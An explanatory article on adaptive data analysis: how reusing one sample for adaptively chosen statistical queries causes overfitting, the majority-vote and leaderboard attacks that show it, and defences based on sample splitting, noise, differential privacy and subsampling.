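# Adaptive data analysis: why repeated queries to one sample can defeat efficient mechanisms even when the distribution is public

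## What is the problem of adaptive data analysis, and what does it mean for the distribution to be public?

Adaptive data analysis, a branch of statistics and theoretical computer science, studies what happens when people ask many questions of one fixed dataset and choose later questions based on earlier answers. Classical sampling theory assumes that researchers choose their questions before gathering the data, but they seldom do. They look at a result, form a new hypothesis and test it on the same records, because new records are expensive or do not exist. The danger is overfitting, where a pattern holds in the records at hand but not in the population they came from. The main question is how many adaptive questions n records can support, and Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, put the figure at about n² for methods that run in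 a reasonable time.

### The game

Theorists state the problem as a game between a *mechanism*, which holds the data and answers questions, and an *analyst*, who asks them. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) uses the following version.

1. A probability distribution D over possible data points stands for the population. A data point might be one patient's record or one labelled photograph.
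2. The mechanism receives a sample S of n points x₁, …, xₙ, drawn independently from D. The analyst does not see S.
3. In each of k rounds the analyst sends a query, which is a function q that gives every possible data point a number between −1 and 1. The mechanism replies with a number in the same range. The analyst may use all earlier replies in choosing the next q.
4. The mechanism fails if even one reply misses the true answer by more than α. The main theorems take α = 1/10.

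The true answer is the average of q over the whole population, written q(D). Questions of this form are called *statistical queries*, a term from a model of learning that Michael Kearns proposed in 1993. The prevalence of a disease is a statistical query, and so is the error rate of a classifier, where q is 1 on the cases the classifier gets wrong and 0 on the rest. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that most standard analyses of independent data can run on such queries without direct access to the records. Some papers let q take any value from 0 to 1, which changes only the constants.

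The analyst may choose its queries in any way. Most real analysts are not trying to make the mechanism fail, but proofs treat the analyst as an adversary because a guarantee against the worst analyst covers all the others. In *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith (2017) describes the aim as finding mechanisms that stay accurate in any exploratory workflow.

The rules measure accuracy against D, and this is what makes the game hard. Accuracy on the sample is trivial. The mechanism computes the sample average

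q(S) = (q(x₁) + … + q(xₙ)) / n

and reports it, with no error at all, for as many queries as the analyst likes. If 3,100 of 10,000 patients in a study carry some genetic marker, then 31% is exactly right as a description of those patients. Whether it is also right for everyone else is a separate matter, and the mechanism has only the 10,000 records from which to judge. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, draw the same contrast with research on data privacy, where the usual measure of accuracy is the sample itself.

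If n is much larger than the number of possible data points, the sample closely matches D and can safely be used to answer every query. The hard cases therefore involve data points with so many attributes that the possible points far outnumber the sample. An *efficient* mechanism is one whose running time grows only polynomially with n and with the length of a data point, so it generally cannot go through all the possible points one by one.

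### The guarantee for queries fixed in advance

Suppose first that the analyst writes down all k queries before anyone draws the sample. Take one of these queries, q. The numbers q(x₁), …, q(xₙ) are then independent draws from a bounded range, each with mean q(D). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of such draws strays from its mean, gives

Pr[ |q(S) − q(D)| ≥ α ] ≤ 2·exp(−α²n/2).

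The union bound extends this to the whole list. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the probability that the sample average misses on any of the k queries is at most

2k·exp(−α²n/2).

With n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the exponent α²n/2 is 50, and exp(−50) is about 1.9 × 10⁻²². For k = 10¹⁵ queries, the bound is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the chance that any answer is off by 0.1 or more is less than one in two million. Solving for n shows that the sample need only grow with the logarithm of k. At α = 0.1, asking ten times as many queries requires about 460 extra points. Elder (2016), in *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis*, uses a collection of slightly biased coins to show that no mechanism can improve on this growth by more than a constant factor.

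Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies once queries depend on the sample, because it requires a function fixed before the draw. If the analyst built q from earlier answers computed from S, then q is a function of S. The values q(x₁), …, q(xₙ) may then not behave like independent draws with mean q(D), because the analyst may have chosen q for its high values on these points.

Smith gives an extreme case that needs only two queries. The analyst designs the first query so that the low-order digits of its sample average encode every point in S. The second query is 1 on the points of S and 0 everywhere else. Its sample average is 1, while its population average is close to 0 if D spreads over many points. Hoeffding's inequality makes such a gap very unlikely for a function fixed before the draw, but the analyst chose this one afterwards.

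A wider union bound extends the argument to adaptive queries, but only to a few of them. It sums over every query that the analyst could have asked, not just the k that it did ask. If each query takes only the values −1 and 1, and the mechanism replies with exact sample averages, then each reply has n + 1 possible values. An analyst who follows a fixed rule therefore has up to (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ candidates for the k-th query. For n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the bound on the failure probability is about 4% at six queries and exceeds 1 at seven. The guarantee now covers only six queries, down from 10¹⁵. The sample average may still be accurate on the seventh query, but the classical argument no longer guarantees it.

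### Where the problem came from

People worried about this problem in practice before it was formulated as a game. Many published findings hold only in the data that produced them. One common explanation is "p-hacking", in which researchers choose variables, comparisons and tests after looking at the data, then report significance levels that assume these choices were made beforehand. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates this with Freedman's paradox. An investigator who wants to explain blood pressure from hundreds of measurements of diet keeps the foods that happen to correlate with it, fits a regression on those foods alone, and runs a textbook significance test. The resulting p-value does not account for the earlier selection of foods.

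The other example is machine-learning contests, in which contestants submit a model, see its score on a hidden holdout set, adjust the model and submit again. Dwork and colleagues point to contests on Kaggle, where a final evaluation on unused data frequently showed that entrants had overfitted to the reused holdout set.

The known remedies were unattractive. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to a full protocol before collecting data, rules out exploration. Collecting fresh data for every question multiplies the amount of data needed by the number of questions. Dwork and colleagues posed the general problem in 2014 and published it in 2015, along with defences based on differential privacy, a technique for limiting what answers reveal about any single record. In August 2014, Hardt and Ullman showed that there is a limit to how many questions efficient defences can answer accurately.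 *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) soon lowered that limit to match what the defences achieve.

### Two senses of "public"

The game does not specify who knows D. In ordinary research nobody does, and Smith remarks that there would otherwise be little reason to collect data. In the impossibility proofs of 2014, however, the analyst chose D and so had information that the mechanism lacked. A natural response is to make the distribution public, but whether this removes the difficulty depends on exactly what becomes public.

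Suppose that both sides know D and can draw from it freely. An unrestricted mechanism can then answer every query accurately, with a failure probability as small as we like. It ignores S and answers each query with the average over a fresh batch of points from D. The analyst committed to the query before those points were drawn, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again in every round, however the analyst chose the query. About 6,600 fresh points per query are enough to answer a hundred million queries to within 0.1, with a total failure probability below one in a million. The replies also reveal nothing about S, because the mechanism never used it. If D is simple enough, the mechanism can compute q(D) exactly; Elder observes that a mechanism that knows the distribution doesn't need samples.

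Only a mechanism confined to its sample can lose under these conditions. Hardt and Ullman call a mechanism *natural* if its answer depends only on the values q(x₁), …, q(xₙ) that the query takes on the sample points. The sample average is natural, with or without added random noise. Hardt and Ullman, and then Steinke and Ullman with fewer queries, constructed an analyst that defeats every natural mechanism, even one with unlimited computing time. In their construction, D is the uniform distribution on the whole numbers from 1 to 2000n, so anyone could work out q(D) by averaging 2000n values. A natural mechanism may not do this, because it must treat two queries alike if they agree on S, even if they differ at every other point and their true answers are far apart. The failure comes from that restriction, so the theorem does not show that questions about a known distribution are hard to answer.

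"Public" can also mean that both sides know the *sampler*, the procedure that picks D at random and then draws the sample from it, but don't know which D it picked. Similarly, anyone can inspect a program that generates encryption keys without learning the key it produces on a particular machine. Elder describes much the same situation as a public prior, a probability distribution over possible populations that the mechanism and analyst both know.

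Here drawing fresh points no longer works. The mechanism can run the sampler as often as it likes, but each run flips new coins and produces a new distribution, so the fresh points can only be used to answer questions about that distribution, not D. The mechanism's only information about D is the sampler's code and its own n points. The analyst starts with only the code. Nissim and colleagues call a sampler and an analyst that exchange no information a *balanced adversary*.

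It was reasonable to hope that a mechanism could do much better against such an opponent. Whatever the analyst manages to learn about D, it learns from the mechanism's own replies, so the mechanism should be able to learn it too. Nissim and colleagues proved that this hope fails for efficient mechanisms. Their theorem is the central claim about public distributions:

*Under standard assumptions of public-key cryptography, there are an efficient sampler and an efficient analyst, both public and exchanging no information, such that every efficient mechanism fails within about n² queries. With probability at least 3/4, up to a negligible term, at least one of its answers misses the population average by more than 1/10.*

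A single public sampler and a single analyst defeat every efficient mechanism, but this does not imply that every public sampler allows such an attack. Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, describes a favourable case in which both sides can draw from a known reference distribution, and the unknown D never gives any point more than a fixed multiple of its reference probability. An efficient mechanism then needs a sample that grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, as it would if the analyst had fixed them all in advance.

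The claim applies only to efficient mechanisms. A mechanism with unlimited computing time could study its sample, work backwards through the sampler's code and break the encryption the attack relies on. The theorem of Nissim and colleagues does not limit how many queries such a mechanism could answer.

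## How do a few hundred harmless queries make the sample average wrong?

With 10,000 data points and an allowed error of 0.1, the classical guarantee for the sample average no longer holds after six adaptive queries, though the average may still be accurate. Smith describes a two-query attack that does make it inaccurate, but the attack doesn't work when each query takes only two values, because the averages are then too coarse to encode the whole sample. With a few hundred such queries, an analyst can still make the sample average inaccurate, using a method that looks much like ordinary research.

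### The majority-vote attack

Suppose each data point is a list of k attributes, and D sets each attribute to +1 or −1 by an independent fair coin flip. D is public and available to the mechanism, but the mechanism still answers each query with the query's average over the n points of S. The attack has three steps.

1. For each j from 1 to k, the analyst asks for the average of the j-th attribute, qⱼ(x) = xⱼ. The true answer is 0. The mechanism replies with the sample average aⱼ = qⱼ(S), which is usually a little above or below 0.
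2. The analyst writes down only the sign of each reply: sⱼ = +1 if aⱼ is positive or zero, and sⱼ = −1 if it is negative.
3. The analyst asks one last query, the majority vote of the attributes after flipping each one to match its sign:

q\*(x) = sign(s₁x₁ + … + sₖxₖ),

with the value 0 for a tie.

The true average of q\* is exactly 0. The attributes of a fresh point from D are independent of the signs, so each flipped attribute sⱼxⱼ is still a fair coin flip, and the majority is as likely to be −1 as +1.

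The points in S are different because they determined the signs. Each aⱼ is an average of n coin flips, so it is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, and |aⱼ| averages about √(2/(πn)). Flipping attribute j to match the sign of aⱼ changes its sample average from aⱼ to |aⱼ|. On a point of S, each of the k votes is therefore more likely to be +1 than −1, with a mean of about √(2/(πn)).

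This lean is tiny, but all k votes lean the same way. Their total on a sample point has mean k·√(2/(πn)) and standard deviation close to √k. Dividing one by the other shows how far the total sits above zero, measured in standard deviations:

δ = √(2/π)·√(k/n).

For a normal variable centred δ standard deviations above zero, the chance of a positive value exceeds the chance of a negative one by about √(2/π)·δ when δ is small. That difference is the average of q\* over the sample, so

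q\*(S) ≈ (2/π)·√(k/n), while q\*(D) = 0.

### Four hundred queries on ten thousand points

When n = 10,000 and k = 400, a typical opening query splits the sample into about 5,040 points on one side and 4,960 on the other, and the analyst labels the larger side +1. Each vote is therefore +1 on a given sample point with a probability of about 50.4%. The 400 votes on a point sum to 3.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The majority is positive on about 54% of the sample points and negative on about 42%, with ties on the rest. The mechanism therefore reports about 0.13, give or take 0.01, for a query whose true average is 0. This exceeds the allowed error of 0.1, so the mechanism loses the game.

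The first 400 replies show no sign of a problem. Their typical error is 0.008, and the largest error is usually about 0.03. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of them is off by 0.1 or more is below 10⁻¹⁸. About 20 of the 400 would pass a significance test at the 5% level, as expected by chance. But the last reply is nearly 13 standard errors from zero, which a textbook test would treat as overwhelming evidence of a real effect.

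The two kinds of error also grow at very different rates. For a sample of 10,000 points the approximate values are as follows.

| Opening queries k | Largest error among them | Error on the last query |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 1,600 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 6,400 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Quadrupling k barely changes the worst of the opening errors but roughly doubles the last one. (At 6,400 queries the error falls slightly short of the formula, because the approximation assumes a small δ.)

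For any one choice of signs made before the draw, the probability of an error as large as 0.127 on the last query is at most about 10⁻³⁵, by Hoeffding's inequality. But the analyst chose the 400 signs using the sample. Those signs pick out one of 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible majority queries. Among so many, some are bound to have a sample average far from the true mean, and the replies to the opening queries lead the analyst to one of them.

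### One adaptive step

The analyst could have written all 400 opening queries before the mechanism drew its sample. Only the final query, which follows them, depends on earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues pointed out that one round of adaptivity is enough to make the sample average wrong, so limiting an analyst to one look back at the results gives no protection.

Asking more than one adaptive query does not seem to help the analyst much here. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied data made of fair coin flips, with an analyst who already knows how k attributes correlate with another attribute in the sample. They identified the single follow-up query with the largest root-mean-square error. Attacks with several adaptive queries gave similar results.

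The analyst can increase the error by weighting the same replies. The simple majority gives a vote with a deviation of 0.001 the same weight as one with a deviation of 0.03, although the second is much more informative about the sample. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, weight each vote by its observed accuracy. They prove that no other rule does better if the opening queries are random and the analyst chooses the final value at each point separately. For small deviations, the best weight is nearly proportional to aⱼ. Repeating the derivation with those weights gives δ = √(k/n) and a final error of about √(2/π)·√(k/n), which raises the report in the example from 0.13 to 0.16.

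### The Gaussian example

Dwork and colleagues gave an early version of the attack in an appendix. Their analyst has n records with d real-valued attributes and wants a linear model, meaning a direction u of length 1 along which the data have a large average. The analyst finds the sign of each attribute's sample average, then combines the signs into one diagonal direction,

u = (s₁, …, s_d)/√d.

Suppose that the attributes are in fact independent standard normal variables, so that the true average along every direction is 0. Along u, the sample average equals the sum of the d absolute errors divided by √d. Each absolute error has mean √(2/(πn)), so the expected total is

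√(2/π)·√(d/n).

Elder describes the diagonal query as compiling the errors of the first d queries into a single error that is typically √d times larger. With 10,000 records and 400 attributes, each with standard deviation 1, the false average is about 0.16. The constant is √(2/π) here because the Gaussian analyst uses the total itself. It is 2/π in the majority vote because using only the total's sign multiplies the constant by another √(2/π).

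Normal variables have no upper limit, so these queries violate the requirement that queries be bounded. Dwork and colleagues fix this by cutting off extreme values and rescaling, which weakens the result by a logarithmic factor. The majority vote doesn't need this fix because its values always lie between −1 and 1.

An honest analyst could easily follow this procedure, because scores are often built by checking which way each variable points and then adding the variables up. Smith gives a similar example from classification, where an analyst measures how well each yes-or-no feature predicts a label, keeps the features that are right more than half the time, and combines them by majority vote. If the labels are random, the resulting classifier looks good on the sample but is useless on new data.

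### The attack on a leaderboard

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applied the majority vote to machine-learning contests. The contest holds a hidden list of n correct labels, each 0 or 1. An entrant submits a list of guesses and learns what fraction are wrong. The attacker submits k random lists, keeps those with an error of at most one half, and then submits the majority guess for each label. In terms of the game above, each list is a query that equals +1 where a guess matches the hidden label and −1 where it does not. A random guess has a true average of 0 whatever the labels are.

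Blum and Hardt proved that with probability 2/3 the final list's reported error is below one half by an amount of order √(k/n). Their attacker discards the lists that scored worse than chance, although reversing every guess in those lists would make them score better than chance. This loses about half the votes and shrinks the gain by a factor of √2. In the example with 400 queries, the last reply would be wrong by 0.09 instead of 0.13.

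By the theorem, the attack works even if every reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is roughly the size of the chance fluctuations the attacker wants to see. Kaggle at the time rounded its scores to five decimal places, which by this criterion would not protect a test set of up to ten billion labels.

They also simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. As the number of submissions grew, the leaderboard showed steady progress, while the error on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half. (They used the same attack to test the Ladder, a leaderboard rule that releases a new score only after a clear improvement.)

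A smaller simulation provides a rough check on the formula. In a university lecture, *Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith and Ullman (2025) describe the version with weighted votes and report that, with n = 1,000 and k = 100, the leaderboard overstates the final classifier's accuracy by about 0.10. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, so halving the errors derived above puts them on the same scale. This gives 0.10 for equal votes and a little over 0.12 for weighted votes.

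The attacker can also start from existing models instead of random guesses. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, built random rules that send each question in a language-model benchmark to one of two existing models, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. Again, only the final submission was adaptive.

### How many queries the sample average survives

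Setting the error formula equal to α shows that the sample average fails once k exceeds about 2.5·α²n. For 10,000 points and an allowed error of 0.1, that is about 250 queries, or about 160 with weighted votes. For a million points, the attack needs about 25,000 queries with equal votes. Under this attack, the number of queries the sample average can answer accurately grows only in proportion to the sample size, whereas for queries fixed in advance it can grow exponentially.

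The obvious alternative is to divide the sample into as many batches as there are queries and answer each query from a fresh batch. Adaptivity then does no harm, but the batches are small. Ten thousand points divided among 401 queries leave 24 per query, and an average of 24 coin flips is typically off by about 0.16. Reusing the whole sample keeps the first 400 answers accurate, but it improves on batching only by constant and logarithmic factors. Smith notes that both methods need a sample that grows at least as fast as k/α², where k is the number of queries and α is the allowed error. Doubling the number of queries therefore requires about twice as much data.

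Feldman and colleagues show that a cleverer analyst could not do much more damage with queries of this kind when the labels are random and the analyst has no prior information about them. The wider union bound for adaptive queries, which covers every final classifier that k exact scores could lead to, limits the gain to the order of √(k·log n/n). The majority vote is within a factor of about √(log n) of that limit.

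This attack relies on answers that equal the sample average or come close to it. A mechanism that used its knowledge of D would correctly answer 0 to the last query. A mechanism that knows nothing about D can also defeat this attack by hiding the small deviations, for example by rounding every answer to the nearest tenth. It will then almost certainly answer 0 to all of the first 400 queries, so the analyst learns no signs, and the majority query is no more likely to have a misleading sample average than a query fixed in advance.

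Rounding alone is a weak defence, because the analyst can adjust the queries to it. The query 0.05 + 0.9·xⱼ has a true average of 0.05, halfway between the rounded values 0 and 0.1, so the reply reveals the sign of the deviation again: 0.1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Fresh random noise in each answer is harder to get around, because it hides deviations of size 1/√n wherever the analyst sets the true average. Neither the Gaussian example nor Blum and Hardt's theorem limits what a mechanism can achieve with noise much larger than 1/√n.

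## How many adaptive queries can an efficient mechanism answer?

A mechanism can resist the majority-vote attack by answering each query from fresh data or by adding noise to its answers. Adding noise works far better on large samples, because the number of queries an efficient mechanism can answer then grows with n², where n is the sample size, rather than roughly with n as it does when the sample is split.

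### A fresh part of the sample for each query

Sample splitting, which answers each query from its own unused part of S, keeps Hoeffding's inequality valid in every round. If the mechanism may fail with probability 5%, each part needs m points, where

2k·exp(−α²m/2) ≤ 0.05.

At α = 0.1 this gives m = 200·ln(40k). With eight queries, each needs about 1,154 points, and splitting 10,000 points evenly gives each 1,250. With nine, each needs about 1,177 but gets only 1,111. Splitting therefore handles eight adaptive queries, two more than the wider union bound guarantees for exact averages.

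Splitting does much better if the mechanism is told when the analyst uses earlier answers. Queries that do not depend on one another's answers can share a part of the sample, so the mechanism needs a new part only for each *round* of adaptivity. The majority-vote attack has two rounds, with 400 queries in the first and one in the second. If the mechanism answers each round from a separate half of a 10,000-point sample, the probability that any answer is off by 0.1 or more is only about 10⁻⁸.

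Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, ran a similar two-round analysis. They measured how 400 attributes correlate with a label, then asked one query based on all the results. Splitting gave the lowest error of the methods they tried. In another analysis, with 400 rounds, exact averages gave large errors on most queries, and adding random noise reduced them. Their software, AdaptFun, computes an upper limit on the number of rounds from the analyst's code, which helps in choosing between splitting and noise.

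Dwork and colleagues found an efficient mechanism that answers exponentially many queries as long as the number of rounds stays well below n², even if the analyst never announces where a round begins. But an adversary can make every query depend on the one before, so that there are as many rounds as queries.

### Adding noise

The Gaussian mechanism answers each query with q(S) + Z, where Z is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the right amount of noise is

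σ ≈ √k/(nα).

For 400 queries on 10,000 points with α = 0.1, σ is 0.02, twice the chance fluctuation of 0.01 that the majority-vote attack exploits. The signs of the replies still carry some information about the sample, but less. With this noise, the earlier derivation gives a sample average of about 0.06 for the final query, down from 0.13. The noisy reply to that query is within 0.1 of the truth about 97% of the time, and the 400 opening replies are all within 0.1 in more than 99% of runs.

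The noise's standard deviation, σ, must grow in proportion to √k because the analyst can reduce the noise by averaging. Averaging the answers to m slightly different versions of one question shrinks the noise by a factor of √m, so an analyst with k queries can shrink it by a factor of up to √k.

The noise must also stay below α, or the answers will be wrong for that reason alone. Setting √k/(nα) ≤ α gives

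n ≥ √k/α², or equivalently k ≤ α⁴n².

Doubling the sample thus allows four times as many queries. Dwork and colleagues first proved a bound of this type, with α^2.5 in place of α², and *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) improved it to α². Both bounds hold up to logarithmic factors.

### Differential privacy

Surviving one attack does not make a mechanism safe against all of them. The general guarantee comes from differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006 to protect the people whose records a dataset contains. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in a single point and any set E of possible outputs,

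Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 0.05, for example, replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.05, plus a tiny additive term δ. In the adaptive game, the outcome is the whole transcript of queries and answers. Bassily and colleagues point out that this stability is useful even when the data are not about people.

Two properties make the definition suit adaptive analysis:

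- **Post-processing.** Anything computed from a private output, without another look at S, is equally private. The analyst sees S only through the answers, so its choice of queries is private too. This holds for every analyst, however clever, and even for one that chose D.
- **Composition.** If each answer is private with parameter ε₁, then k adaptive answers together are private with a parameter of roughly ε₁√k, up to a logarithmic factor. The losses add up like the steps of a random walk, so they grow more slowly than k.

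Changing one data point moves a sample average by at most 2/n, so adding Gaussian noise of size σ makes one answer private with ε₁ of order 1/(nσ). For k answers, the total ε is of order √k/(nσ), and choosing σ = √k/(nα) makes it about α.

### Why a private mechanism does not overfit

Bassily and colleagues give a short proof that an analyst cannot use private answers to find a query on which the sample is misleading on average. For simplicity, suppose that queries take values between 0 and 1.

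1. Run the whole interaction on S, and let q be a query the analyst chooses at the end. Its sample average q(S) is the mean of q(x₁), …, q(xₙ), so it is enough to study one point xᵢ.
2. Replace xᵢ in the sample with a fresh draw from D and run the interaction again, ending with a query q′. By differential privacy, the expected value of q(xᵢ) is at most e^ε times the expected value of q′(xᵢ), plus δ.
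3. The second run never used xᵢ, so xᵢ is a fresh point as far as q′ is concerned. The expected value of q′(xᵢ) is therefore the expected value of q′(D). This equals the expected value of q(D), because both runs used n independent draws from D.

The same argument works in the other direction, so the expected values of q(S) and q(D) differ by at most e^ε − 1 + δ, which is close to ε when ε and δ are small. The bound doubles for queries with values between −1 and 1.

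Exact averages fail at the second step because the majority vote adds up each point's small influence on the 400 signs. Noise hides this influence, so the chosen query has nearly the same distribution whether or not xᵢ is included.

This proof limits only the average gap, but the game requires all k answers to be accurate at once. To bound the error of every answer, Bassily and colleagues suppose the mechanism fails with probability β. They imagine about 1/β separate interactions, each on its own sample, and a monitor that knows D and picks the worst query from all of them. Each data point affects only one interaction, so the monitor's choice is as private as a single run. With constant probability the monitor would find a query with a large error, but a version of the swapping argument for many samples rules this out.

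*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler proof. It compares S with a second sample, drawn after the interaction from the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible sample given the transcript. The second sample has the same statistical relation to the transcript as S, so if the answers reliably match S, they must also reliably match the second sample. The mechanism gave its answers before the second sample was drawn, so they can match it reliably only if they are close to the posterior average of each query. Differential privacy limits how far the transcript can shift the posterior away from D, which keeps that average close to the true answer.

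The result is a *transfer theorem*: a mechanism that is private and accurate on its sample is also accurate on the population. In the version of Jung and colleagues, suppose that the mechanism is (ε, δ)-private and that, with probability at least 1 − b, all its answers are within a of the sample averages. Then for any positive c and d, all its answers are within

a + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the true answers, with probability at least 1 − b/c − δ/d.

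### Noise against splitting in numbers

Jung and colleagues observe that this research had barely affected practice, partly because earlier theorems guaranteed an improvement over sample splitting only on enormous datasets. Their own theorem has explicit constants, so it can be applied to the game with queries between −1 and 1, α = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. The table shows how many queries each method is guaranteed to answer.

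| Sample size n | Sample splitting | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 63 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 504 | about 830 |
| 10,000,000 | about 4,200 | about 65,000 |

With roughly 600,000 data points, both methods handle about 320 queries. With fewer points, splitting has the better guarantee, even though the number of queries it handles grows more slowly with sample size.

The theorem guarantees only these figures, and a mechanism may stay accurate for far more queries. On 10,000 points the theorem does not cover even one noisy answer, although noise of 0.02 is enough to withstand the 401-query majority vote. Part of that difference arises because the proof's bounds are loose. The rest may arise because the theorem must also cover analysts who can cause larger errors than the majority vote does.

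### Answering from random subsamples

The mechanism can also get its randomness from the choice of data. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, analysed a mechanism that adds no noise at all. It answers a query with values between 0 and 1 in three steps:

1. Draw m points from S at random, with replacement.
2. Turn each drawn point x into a vote, which is 1 with probability q(x) and 0 otherwise.
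3. Report the fraction of votes that are 1.

The number of votes needed is about ln(k/β)/α², where β is the allowed probability of failure. The sample size is of order √(k·ln(k/β)·ln(1/β))/α², which is again √k/α² up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, 2,500 draws from the 10,000 points give a random error of about 0.02 on a query with values −1 and 1, as much as the Gaussian noise did.

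Subsampling works because each vote reveals little about the sample. Blanc proves that the replies to k queries, with m votes each, have mutual information of at most 4km/n with the sample, where mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. That is 4km/n² per data point, which is small when the total number of votes, km, is well below n². The proof doesn't use differential privacy, because subsampling alone may not be private enough for the transfer theorem to give a useful bound.

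The mechanism is fast because it reads only part of the sample for each query, and it is more accurate on queries that vary little across the population. For example, if its settings allow an error of 0.05 on a trait that half the population has, the error is at most 0.01 on a trait that 1% have. The result also covers analysts who use no mechanism. If each analysis takes w random points and returns one of r possible results, a sample of order w√(kr) points is large enough to keep k adaptive analyses representative. Blanc notes that many common algorithms, such as stochastic gradient descent, already subsample their data.

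### The best known dependence on α

For about a decade, improvements to the √k/α² bound changed only logarithmic factors. The largest of k Gaussian draws grows with √(log k), so the Gaussian mechanism needs a slightly larger sample to keep every answer accurate. Dagan and Kur's *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy* (2020) avoids this increase by using noise that never exceeds a fixed limit.

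In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, improved the dependence on α itself. Their mechanism needs a sample of order

√k/α + 1/α²,

up to logarithmic factors. This nearly matches the known lower bound. For large k, the number of queries rises from about α⁴n² to about α²n².

The older mechanisms need noise smaller than α, and they also need ε to be about α so that sample averages stay close to true ones. Gribelyuk and colleagues drop the second requirement and keep ε near a constant. This reduces the noise to about √k/n but allows the plain sample average to drift too far from the true one. They then prove that some mild reweighting of the sample points still gives accurate answers to every query the analyst asked.

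The mechanism has to search for these weights. It divides the sample into about log(1/α) blocks, each with its own weights, and compares the answers of neighbouring blocks. When two answers differ by too much, it adjusts the weights to bring them closer. The total possible progress is fixed and each correction uses up part of it, so there are at most about 1/α² corrections, up to logarithms, however many queries arrive. Corrections become rarer from one block to the next. The last block keeps equal weights and is involved in so few corrections that its plain average remains reliable. The published answers come from the first block, with noise added.

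The mechanism is efficient because it stores only one weight and one score per sample point. A ChatGPT model contributed substantially to its design, and the main results have a computer-checked proof in Lean. The improvement is asymptotic, however, because the bound includes the fifth power of a logarithm. For 1,000 queries at α = 0.1 and a 5% failure rate, that factor is about 360,000, while the better dependence on α reduces the required sample size by a factor of only 10.

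### Exponentially many queries, given enough time

A mechanism that may run for a very long time can answer far more than n² queries. *Private multiplicative weights*, which Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum published in 2010, builds a guess Q at the distribution D and uses the sample only to correct it. Q is made up of |X| weights, one for each possible data point. The version that Gribelyuk and colleagues describe, for queries with values between 0 and 1, works as follows.

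1. Start with equal weights on all |X| possible points.
2. When a query q arrives, compute its average under the guess, q(Q).
3. Test privately, using the sample, whether q(Q) is within about α/2 of the true answer. If it is, reply with q(Q).
4. If q(Q) is too low, multiply the weight of every point x by e^(α·q(x)). If it is too high, multiply by e^(−α·q(x)). Rescale the weights to sum to 1, and reply with a noisy estimate from the sample.

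A reply from step 3 reveals almost nothing about the sample, because anyone who knows the earlier replies could compute q(Q). The test adds noise to both the gap and the threshold, and its privacy loss does not grow with the number of queries that pass. Only corrections add substantially to the privacy loss. The relative entropy between D and Q, a measure of how far the guess is from the truth, starts at no more than ln|X|. Each correction reduces it by at least α²/4, and it cannot fall below zero. So the mechanism makes at most 4·ln|X|/α² corrections, however many queries the analyst asks.

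The sample size follows from the earlier formula. The sample has to support about log|X|/α² noisy corrections instead of k noisy answers, and putting that number in place of k in √k/α² gives √(log|X|)/α³. The private tests must also be right on every query, which adds a factor of log k. Bassily and colleagues accordingly obtain

n ≈ √(log|X|)·log k/α³.

Solving this for k gives about 2^(α³n/√(log|X|)) queries. At a fixed α, the number of adaptive queries allowed grows exponentially with the sample size n, as it does for queries fixed in advance.

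The 2026 mechanism can also serve as the corrector here, and it lowers α³ to α². But it raises the factor log k to log⁵k, so the older bound is still better when k is very large. The new result also doesn't match the lower bound for a known finite set of data points, in which √(log|X|) is divided by α rather than α².

The obstacle is the table of weights. If each data point records 20 yes-or-no attributes, |X| is about a million and the mechanism is practical. With 400 attributes, as in the majority-vote example, the mechanism makes at most about 111,000 corrections at α = 0.1, but the table has 2⁴⁰⁰ entries, more than any computer could store. The running time grows in proportion to |X|, which is exponential in the length of a data point.

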